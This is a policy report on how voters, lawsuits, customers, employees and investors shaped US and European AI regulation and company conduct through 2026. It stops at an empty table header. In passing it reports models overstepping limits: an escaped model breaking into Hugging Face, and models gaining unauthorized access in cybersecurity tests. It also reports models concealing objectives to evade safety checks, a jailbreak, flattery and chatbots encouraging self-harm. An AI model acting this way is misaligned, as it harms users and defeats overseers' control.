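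Abbott changed sides but still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a halt to new approvals until the legislature could pass restrictions. Democrats who had taken hard positions on data centers also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, where many are being built, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, wants to pause construction across the state, as does Hannah Pingree in Maine.

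Politicians can act on the result without settling what caused it. Within two days of the vote, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, predicted that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas".

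## How public pressure becomes law, or fails to

For years, large majorities of Americans have favored rules for AI, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI. A few states had passed laws. The toughest federal action came from the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models in June 2026, when few voters yet considered AI a priority.

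### Why Congress has not acted

Party leaders decide which bills get a vote, and they have given AI very little time. House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, including one that would make developers of advanced AI report incidents and submit to outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate was no faster, even in the week after Coxon's resignation. Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of the proposals from Kennedy, Hawley and Sanders (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were publicly pressing their leaders to hold a vote on a joint bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

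Leaders had little to lose by waiting, because so few voters gave AI much weight. AI companies, by contrast, follow every bill closely.

The best-documented case of lobbying concerns an executive order, which a president can change quickly. Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI on May 21, 2026, but called off the event. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that he reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The draft would have let the government examine a new model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the order that Trump signed on June 2 allowed 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found only one other notable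 difference between the two versions, a consulting role for the Secretary of Commerce. If the calls caused the delay, they cut the maximum review period by two-thirds but did not stop the order.

Trump gave competition with China as his reason. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, according to Newsday, and he did not want to endanger that lead. In early October he also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The argument depends on how much a rule would slow American developers. Requiring them to publish safety plans would hardly delay a model, while a licensing process might delay one by months. Politicians also seem to find the argument more persuasive than voters do, since fewer than half of adults in the AP-NORC poll called competing with China extremely or very important.

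Supporters of federal rules have also disagreed about whether those rules should replace state laws. In a proposal for a federal framework, OpenAI argued that the federal government has classified intelligence and secure computing facilities that no private company can replicate. That is a good reason for a federal role in testing, but it does not require states to give up their own laws.

### State laws after a veto

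California and New York acted while Congress did not, although their governors removed or rejected the strictest provisions.

| Measure | Main duties for developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Write a safety plan before training a very large model, be able to shut it down, hire outside auditors, and hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk of disaster | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
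| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, to take effect in 2027 |
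| California SB 243 | Tell users of companion chatbots that they are talking to AI if they might think otherwise, have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and remind minors to take breaks | Newsom signed it in October 2025 |

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have let the state's attorney general sue a developer whose neglect led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Encode and other campaign groups promoted the bill, and Hinton and many Hollywood actors endorsed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The legislature passed it by a wide margin, but Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest models, whatever their use, and could give the public a false sense of security.

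Both sides commissioned polls on SB 1047. The AI Policy Institute, which favored the bill, found that between 59 and 70 percent of Californians supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28 percent in favor when its question warned of fines on startups and companies leaving the state. Most voters had probably never heard of the bill, so each poll largely measured how people reacted to the description it gave them. Majority support that depends so heavily on wording puts little pressure on a governor.

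The campaign did keep AI safety legislation on the agenda. Newsom sought advice from a group of experts whose leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had criticized SB 1047. The group recommended transparency, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to follow that approach. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a similar shift from liability toward transparency in several states, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047. It found that SB 53, the RAISE Act and a Michigan bill would all require major developers to publish their safety and security protocols. The largest companies already published such documents, so this requirement was much easier for them to accept, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. But under SB 53, a company that ignores its own published framework can now be fined up to $1 million.

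New York also weakened its AI safety legislation, but within a single bill. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Industry groups lobbied Governor Hochul for months. She negotiated changes that dropped the ban, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and brought the act close to California's law. Lawmakers had to accept them because she could otherwise have vetoed the bill.

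SB 243, the companion chatbot law, had the most help from the press. News of teenagers' deaths and their parents' lawsuits gave legislators named victims, and one bereaved mother campaigned for the bill. Unlike SB 53, the law lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But even with public sympathy at its strongest, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed SB 243. The stricter bill would have kept minors away from companion chatbots unless the company could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. Technology companies had campaigned against it, and Newsom said it might amount to a ban on minors using such products.

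### The fight over preemption

Congress has also refused the AI industry's main request, preemption of state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Senate rules let a budget bill pass by a simple majority only if its provisions concern the budget. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition of receiving federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported.

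On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Republican governors, attorneys general from both parties and child-safety groups had opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a shorter moratorium with Ted Cruz, then abandoned it after critics said its exceptions would not protect children. The count overstates the opposition, because supporters of the moratorium, including Cruz, voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. The public played little direct part in the vote, but opponents argued in terms any voter could understand that Congress was about to cancel laws protecting children.

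Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption, this time by attaching it to the annual defense bill, and failed. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states that had them. A president cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remained in force. The order also called for a federal preemption law that would leave child-safety laws alone, an exception that fits the lesson of the Senate vote.

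In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted the Great American AI Act, which offered federal rules for frontier developers in exchange for broad preemption of state laws. *US Federal*, an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, found that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers and catastrophic risk but would spare state rules on companion chatbots, which parents had fought for.

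The draft federal rules were stronger in some respects than the state laws they would replace, and weaker in others. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, whereas the state definitions generally did. But the draft's definition left out models that deceive their developers to escape controls or monitoring, which the state laws covered. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it preempted so much state law.

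In July, the sponsors and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which narrowed the preemption. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presented the bill as a national, risk-based framework. According to Policy Gradients, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while generally leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. Trahan's revised version, published by early December, no longer preempted stronger state laws, and Obernolte was no longer a sponsor. He might have left for other reasons, but the timing suggests that much Republican support still depends on preemption.

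### The White House changes course

Trump began his second term by canceling President Biden's order on AI, which had asked developers for safety evaluations. For months afterward, Bullock wrote, Trump's officials dismissed national-security concerns about AI and mainly tried to preempt state safety laws. They changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that by May 5 the Commerce Department had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models.

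The order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary process. Security agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair weaknesses before criminals find them. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described the order as postponing a decision on rules.

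Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the public version of Mythos. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone, although Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government apparently acted because Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Transformer called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The models returned on July 1.

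On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI got approval for a broad release about two weeks later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that the framework was voluntary "in name only" because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. The word "licensing" may suggest more order than there was, since a licensing system normally has published criteria and a right of appeal. But Conner's point about the effect is hard to dispute, because a company that waits for the government's permission to release a product is acting as if it needed a license.

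### Whether voters or security officials drove the change

Security officials almost certainly had more to do with the June measures than voters did. The change came within weeks of the Mythos announcement, and even in August only 11 percent of Americans named AI as a priority. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the West Wing and the National Security Council were behind the push, and that the leading developers cooperated to avoid harsher measures. NOTUS described an internal debate between federal agencies that wanted to prepare for disruptive AI and officials who wanted to regulate technology companies lightly.

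The order's content fits this account. Voters worried about jobs, children and electricity bills, while the order dealt with hacking and gave the NSA the central role. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) noted that the order gave no role to the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which had examined models for safety since the Biden administration.

The secrecy is even stronger evidence, because a president who wants credit for protecting the public publicizes what he has done. Trump signed the order without a ceremony, and his administration declined to publish the framework after finishing it in August. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it.

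Public opinion may still have made the change easier. Most Republican voters wanted more regulation of AI, so Trump risked little by tightening control. Both Transformer and Conner thought the action against Anthropic could also have been partly due to hostility to the company, which had been fighting the Defense Department in court. The limits on GPT-5.6 are some evidence against this, because OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration. But officials may have started the practice to punish Anthropic and then extended it to everyone.

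Voters are a more plausible cause of what the White House did in September. On September 29, three weeks after Coxon's resignation and five weeks before the midterms, Trump gathered technology executives at the White House in front of photographers. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump then announced a task force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, so a security official also leads the more public effort. By mid-October the task force had told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure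 to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company also aims to hold a review by independent board members by then. But Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

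This resembles the independent safety standards that most Americans wanted in a Quinnipiac poll, but the companies will choose their own auditors and write their own standards. The federal testing center, now renamed, could provide a more independent check. But in November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices.

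The June measures kept models off the market even though voters hardly noticed them, while the September accord, which addressed a public alarm, has so far produced only promises. One likely reason is that officials worried about hacking wanted a specific result, while an administration facing anxious voters also benefits from being seen to act.

### Three bills and a ban

By early December three bills would have replaced voluntary arrangements with law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws. The table adds Sanders's proposal, which takes a different approach:

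| Proposal | Sponsors | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Submit to checks by independent organizations, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, after checks by independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Admit government evaluators, meet federal safety standards even for internal use, and accept liability for unintended acts of their models against third parties |
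| Superintelligence ban | Sen. Bernie Sanders, independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, Democrat | Not build superintelligence; Sanders also wants a pause in AI development |

The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal control over model releases into a legal process. This could appeal both to people who want more safety and to people who mainly fear what a president might do with secret powers. Conner, who is partly in the second group, accepted that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wanted Congress to require disclosure, give companies access to the courts and perhaps keep the power to overrule the president.

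The SAFE AI Act goes further than the other two because it also covers what happens before release. Its regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities, or the resources the developer puts into building them, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that the regulator could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The regulator could also require companies to slow down. In Quinnipiac's September poll, more Americans wanted that than wanted companies to stop, as Sanders does.

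Timing is the main weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Trump signed it in January 2027, they would take effect in July 2028, and developers would have released several more generations of models by then.

Democrats will control Congress from January, so these bills should at least get hearings. Passing them is much harder because Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor and the other two bills have none. A law is most likely if the White House decides it wants legal backing for what it already does, but it would probably demand preemption in return. Sanders's ban is the least likely to pass, because even Republicans alarmed by Coxon's warning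 called for guardrails rather than a halt.

### Which rules people prefer

Polls that ask whether people want AI regulation reveal little about which kind they want. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Participants were shown pairs of invented regulatory proposals and chose one from each. Each proposal favored either innovation or safety, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. By varying these features, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

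Safety mattered most. People chose proposals that favored it 12 percentage points more often than proposals that favored innovation, or about 56 percent of the time against 44. These figures understate the preference, because some pairs offered the same objective twice and so gave people no choice on that point. If chance set the objective of each proposal separately, as is usual in such experiments, half of the pairs were like this. The share who chose safety when the two proposals differed, *x*, then follows from

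0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × *x* = 56

which gives 62 percent. People also preferred governments to companies and international to national rules, but only by about 3 points each.

Americans were among those who favored safety most strongly, and they preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies. Lundgren and Tallberg concluded that US policy, which emphasizes innovation and the market, matched public preferences less well than the European or Chinese approach, even among Americans. But participants rated even the less popular kinds of regulation above the middle of the scale, so many voters might accept something like the September accord, even though it leaves companies in charge.

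Other results from the study help explain why the mismatch lasts. People with high incomes, good educations and professional or managerial jobs cared less about putting safety first, and legislators and lobbyists mostly belong to this group. Support for regulation did not depend on political ideology, so neither party could expect to gain much by championing it. Support was higher among people who considered AI risky, which suggests that a serious accident could raise it further.

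The study's main limitation is that its proposals concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare rather than frontier models as such. The samples matched each country's population by age, gender and education but were not probability samples. Respondents also gave up nothing by choosing between invented proposals, so the study shows what people prefer but not how much they care.

### Europe and Britain as tests

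The idea that public opinion determines AI law does not fit the European Union or Britain well. Germans and Britons, along with Americans, had the strongest preferences for safety in the study, so if the idea were right, the EU and Britain should both be tightening their rules.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT and most of the public concern. The EU scrambled to revise the act in 2023 to cover generative models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In November 2025, weeks before Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 until as late as December 2027. Large European companies, but not the public, had asked for a delay. The Trump administration had also criticized the act, and the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

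Despite the delay, the EU kept the duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had begun to apply in August 2025 and matter most to frontier developers. CSIS saw an emerging consensus among American states and foreign governments that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. This is also the rule the largest companies have objected to least.

European opinion may also partly follow what lawmakers propose. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on which parties people favored and on whether they thought the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, was adequate. A single survey cannot show which opinion came first.

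Britain is the clearer case of public pressure failing to become law. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, and it won a large majority in Parliament. By the end of 2025 the government had still not introduced a bill. It had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which continued to test frontier models under voluntary agreements. Ministers wanted American investment and good relations with Trump, and few voters were likely to punish them for breaking this promise.

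Governments moved much faster when AI had identifiable victims. In January 2026 people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualized images of real women and children, and the story led the British news for days. The government promptly announced that it would bring into force a ban Parliament had passed the year before on creating intimate images of adults without their consent.

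## Pressure from customers, parents, employees and investors

Customers and employees have sometimes made an AI company change course within days, and OpenAI promised parental controls on the day it was sued by the parents of a teenager who had died. None of these changes required a new law. Most concerned harm to particular users or a product that people were already paying for, and some of the pressure worked against safety measures. In 2026 investors received an unusually blunt warning about human extinction, but there is little sign that they have asked any developer to be more careful.

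### Parents and the courts

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, mostly made by other users. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with some of these characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, and the New York Times covered the story prominently. Character.AI announced new measures on the day she filed, including a pop-up that directs users to a suicide hotline. It later built a more restricted model for minors and began sending parents a weekly summary of the time their children spent on the app.

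A year after Garcia sued, the company went much further and announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters starting November 25, 2025, and would check users' ages. Garcia's suit was only one reason. Other families had also sued, federal regulators had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and California had just passed its chatbot law. The ban also put little of the company's business at risk, since fewer than a tenth of users said they were under 18 and adults could keep using the characters as before.

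Garcia settled before a verdict. Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI sought bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and hoped to sell itself under court supervision. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It had also struggled to make money and had lost its founders and dozens of employees to Google, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

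Kentucky's attorney general is still suing Character.ai. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that a newly unredacted version of the complaint describes 2025 conversations in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users, some of them children, to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi could not reproduce this behavior in October 2026, after the company had added safeguards. Bankruptcy normally halts private suits against a company but not a state's enforcement of its laws, though the state may struggle to collect any money.

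Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. He died in April 2025. His parents found the conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on August 26. They alleged that ChatGPT had given him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's monitoring system had repeatedly flagged his messages but no one had acted on them. OpenAI replied that he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had evaded its safeguards by saying he was writing about a character, and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times.

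Besides damages, the Raines asked the court to make OpenAI verify users' ages, provide parental controls, automatically end conversations about methods of self-harm and accept audits by an independent monitor. On the day they sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and said that parental controls were coming. It released them on September 29. Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours, turn off features and receive an alert if OpenAI thinks the child may be in danger. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating from users' behavior whether they were under 18 and applying stricter rules to those it judged to be minors.

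The suit probably caused at least part of this. OpenAI had already said in early August that it was working on detecting distress, but the parental controls came five weeks after the complaint and matched one of its demands. OpenAI did not agree to the demands for outside audits or for ending every such conversation automatically. Parental controls help only if a family sets them up, and a teenager can unlink the accounts, although the parent then gets a notice.

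A later case may test whether the changes were enough. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, alleges that his 15-year-old son Mathias told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in March 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). He says ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Mathias died in April. If a court accepts his father's account, the protections OpenAI had introduced months earlier failed in this case.

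### Where the cases stand

Courts have moved far more slowly than the companies. At the end of January 2026 a San Francisco judge put 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', into a single coordinated proceeding, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that the suits were on hold until the courts assigned one judge to handle the questions they share. In August Judge Ethan Schulman was still deciding which lawyers would lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December 1 the proceeding had grown to 33 suits.

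The main legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can sue under strict liability, which requires them to show that a design defect caused the harm but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would leave the families only with claims that are harder to prove, such as negligence. A ruling for the families would affect every chatbot developer, so it could matter more than the damages in any one case.

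States have also begun to sue, starting with Florida in June 2026. Its case against OpenAI spent part of the summer in federal court before a judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On October 14, eight more attorneys general filed suits that shared lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the suits mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, alleging that it told parents and the public its products were safe when they were not. A state can generally prove deception without proving that a chatbot caused anyone's death.

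Besides harm to children, the states' complaints cite the escaped model that broke into Hugging Face and a pledge on computing power for safety research that OpenAI allegedly did not keep. Iowa's attorney general added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Few voters would follow a case about agent testing alone, but a jury that hears about harm to teenagers may now also hear about how OpenAI tests its agents.

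### The customers who wanted GPT-4o back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which many users liked for its warmth. That warmth was also a safety problem. In April, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their bad ideas, and it said GPT-5 flattered users less. Users immediately protested on Reddit and X. Some said their work depended on the old model, and others wrote as if they had lost a friend.

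Altman promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it returned within a week. Free users, who could not threaten to cancel a subscription, had to stay with GPT-5. OpenAI also made GPT-5 friendlier. Altman acknowledged that withdrawing the old models so suddenly had been a mistake, but he also wrote that he did not want a chatbot to reinforce a fragile user's delusions.

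About two weeks later the Raines sued over conversations with GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law represents several families, and its *Case Update* says that the first suits the court coordinated arose from the same model. The model OpenAI had restored at its customers' request was therefore one that grieving parents considered defective. Subscribers know how pleasant their own conversations are, but they usually don't learn what the model tells other users who are suicidal.

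OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Its admirers protested again, but this time OpenAI did not give in. That 0.1 percent may still have been hundreds of thousands of people, but they were too few to threaten OpenAI's revenue. The lawsuits gave OpenAI another reason to retire the model, though it did not attribute the decision to them.

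### Customers and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department put one very large customer at odds with many small ones. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department moved to label the company a "supply-chain risk". OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night.

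Many consumers sided with Anthropic. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent on February 28, to almost four times the previous day's number. Downloads of Claude rose 51 percent, and it became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States. These are the best public figures, but they cover only people's reactions over a weekend. Removing an app does not cancel a subscription, and an ordinary day's uninstalls are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. The boycott campaign QuitGPT claimed well over a million participants, but that figure is less useful because it included people who had only signed a pledge or shared a message.

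On March 2 Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and said OpenAI would add wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. This was a real concession, and it came within three days. But OpenAI kept the contract, and outsiders cannot check how the department uses its models. Employees were also objecting at the time, so the concession cannot be credited to customers alone.

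The department, a large customer, did lasting damage to Anthropic. By mid-June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company kept its two limits throughout. Consumers rewarded Anthropic with a surge of downloads, but the government tried to cut it off from a whole market, which is a discouraging lesson for other developers.

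### What employees can threaten

Few people can do frontier AI research, and companies pay enormous sums for them. In 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal that brought it Character.AI's two founders and dozens of their colleagues. One founder, Noam Shazeer, has since moved to OpenAI, as Dupré noted. A developer that drives such people away loses months of work, and they may join a competitor.

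OpenAI's employees showed their power in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Their revolt weakened a check on the company, because the board's job was to put OpenAI's mission before profit. Employees also had a financial interest in the outcome, since a planned sale of their shares depended on the company surviving.

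One employee's refusal to sign an exit agreement led OpenAI to loosen its restrictions on former staff. In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticize it or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher worried about catastrophic risk, had refused to sign, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth. Other employees were angry because they could lose equity too. Altman apologized, and within a week OpenAI had released most former staff from the promise and said it would not take back their equity. This let more people warn the public about OpenAI's models, though it did not change how the company tested them.

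Employee petitions put less pressure on a company than mass resignations because the signers keep working. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, more than 300 Google employees and more than 60 at OpenAI signed a letter asking their employers to support Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned over the company's own agreement with the Pentagon, but OpenAI did not withdraw from it. When a petition does succeed, the company may later reverse its concession. After about 4,000 Google employees petitioned against a military drone project in 2018, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its AI principles in February 2025.

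On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. If hundreds left together, developers might struggle to replace their knowledge. Developers could cope much more easily with departures spread over a year, and the remaining staff would on average care less about safety. Those who leave also give up access to unreleased models and any say in how their employer tests them. Coxon's account was persuasive partly because colleagues who still worked at Anthropic confirmed it. A credible threat to leave may therefore achieve more than leaving, but employers will stop believing it if nobody ever leaves.

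Share offerings could change how much pressure employees put on AI developers. Employees often stay because they cannot yet sell their equity. Once they can, they lose less money by resigning in protest, though many will also own shares whose price depends on the company's next model.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its offering documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, a column written in the week Coxon resigned, suggested mock risk factors for the prospectus, beginning with the collapse of civilization. The real prospectus, published on October 26, contained similar risk factors.

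Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic had warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. The company wrote that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which might reduce its ability to measure their alignment. Because Claude writes much of the company's code and does some of its safety research, a misaligned model could also undermine that research.

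Anthropic also treated its reputation as a financial risk. It expected that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, because customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. It listed Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks. An anonymous post, 0dev's *Anthropic IPO Prospectus Lists Public Resistance to AI as Key Risk*, says the prospectus also covers public hostility to AI and local opposition to data centers. The post says investors at pitch meetings asked about competition, profit margins and construction delays. If that is accurate, they were more interested in Anthropic's growth than in the safety of its models.

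Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared the length of these sections across technology companies. Anthropic's was the longest, at 69,800 words. It was about four and a half times as long as Meta's, but Meta first sold shares in 2012. The quantum-computing company Quantinuum is a fairer comparison. Its section had 50,400 words, which made Anthropic's a little under 40 percent longer.

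Listing a risk is weak evidence that a company has changed its conduct. Every company selling shares to the American public must describe the risks it faces, and it has a strong reason to list too many, because investors who lose money will find it harder to argue that nobody warned them. Describing a risk does not oblige the company to reduce it, so Anthropic could publish the same paragraph about extinction whatever it spent on safety.

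Statements about past events are more useful to investors because a company can be liable if they are false. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. Investors can ask what the company did afterward and compare its answer with the next year's report.

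Some investors may read the extinction warning as the kind of marketing that Luccioni and LaCroix describe. Warnings that the company may lose the ability to check its own product, or that insurers may be unable to cover the damage, seem less likely to appeal to investors.

Once Anthropic goes public, shareholders may push it to be less cautious. The company told investors that its success depends on having the best models, and that capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* reports that the company spends almost all of its revenue on research and development, compared with up to 15 percent at Google. The article predicted that analysts might call Anthropic "slow and too safe" if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot first. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may weigh other interests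 against profit and decline to race, but shareholders can still sell their shares. OpenAI was preparing its own public offering in September, so it may soon face the same pressure.

### Why visible harm moves companies sooner

These are the fastest changes that can reasonably be linked to each kind of pressure:

| Source of pressure | Harms it notices | Fastest change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
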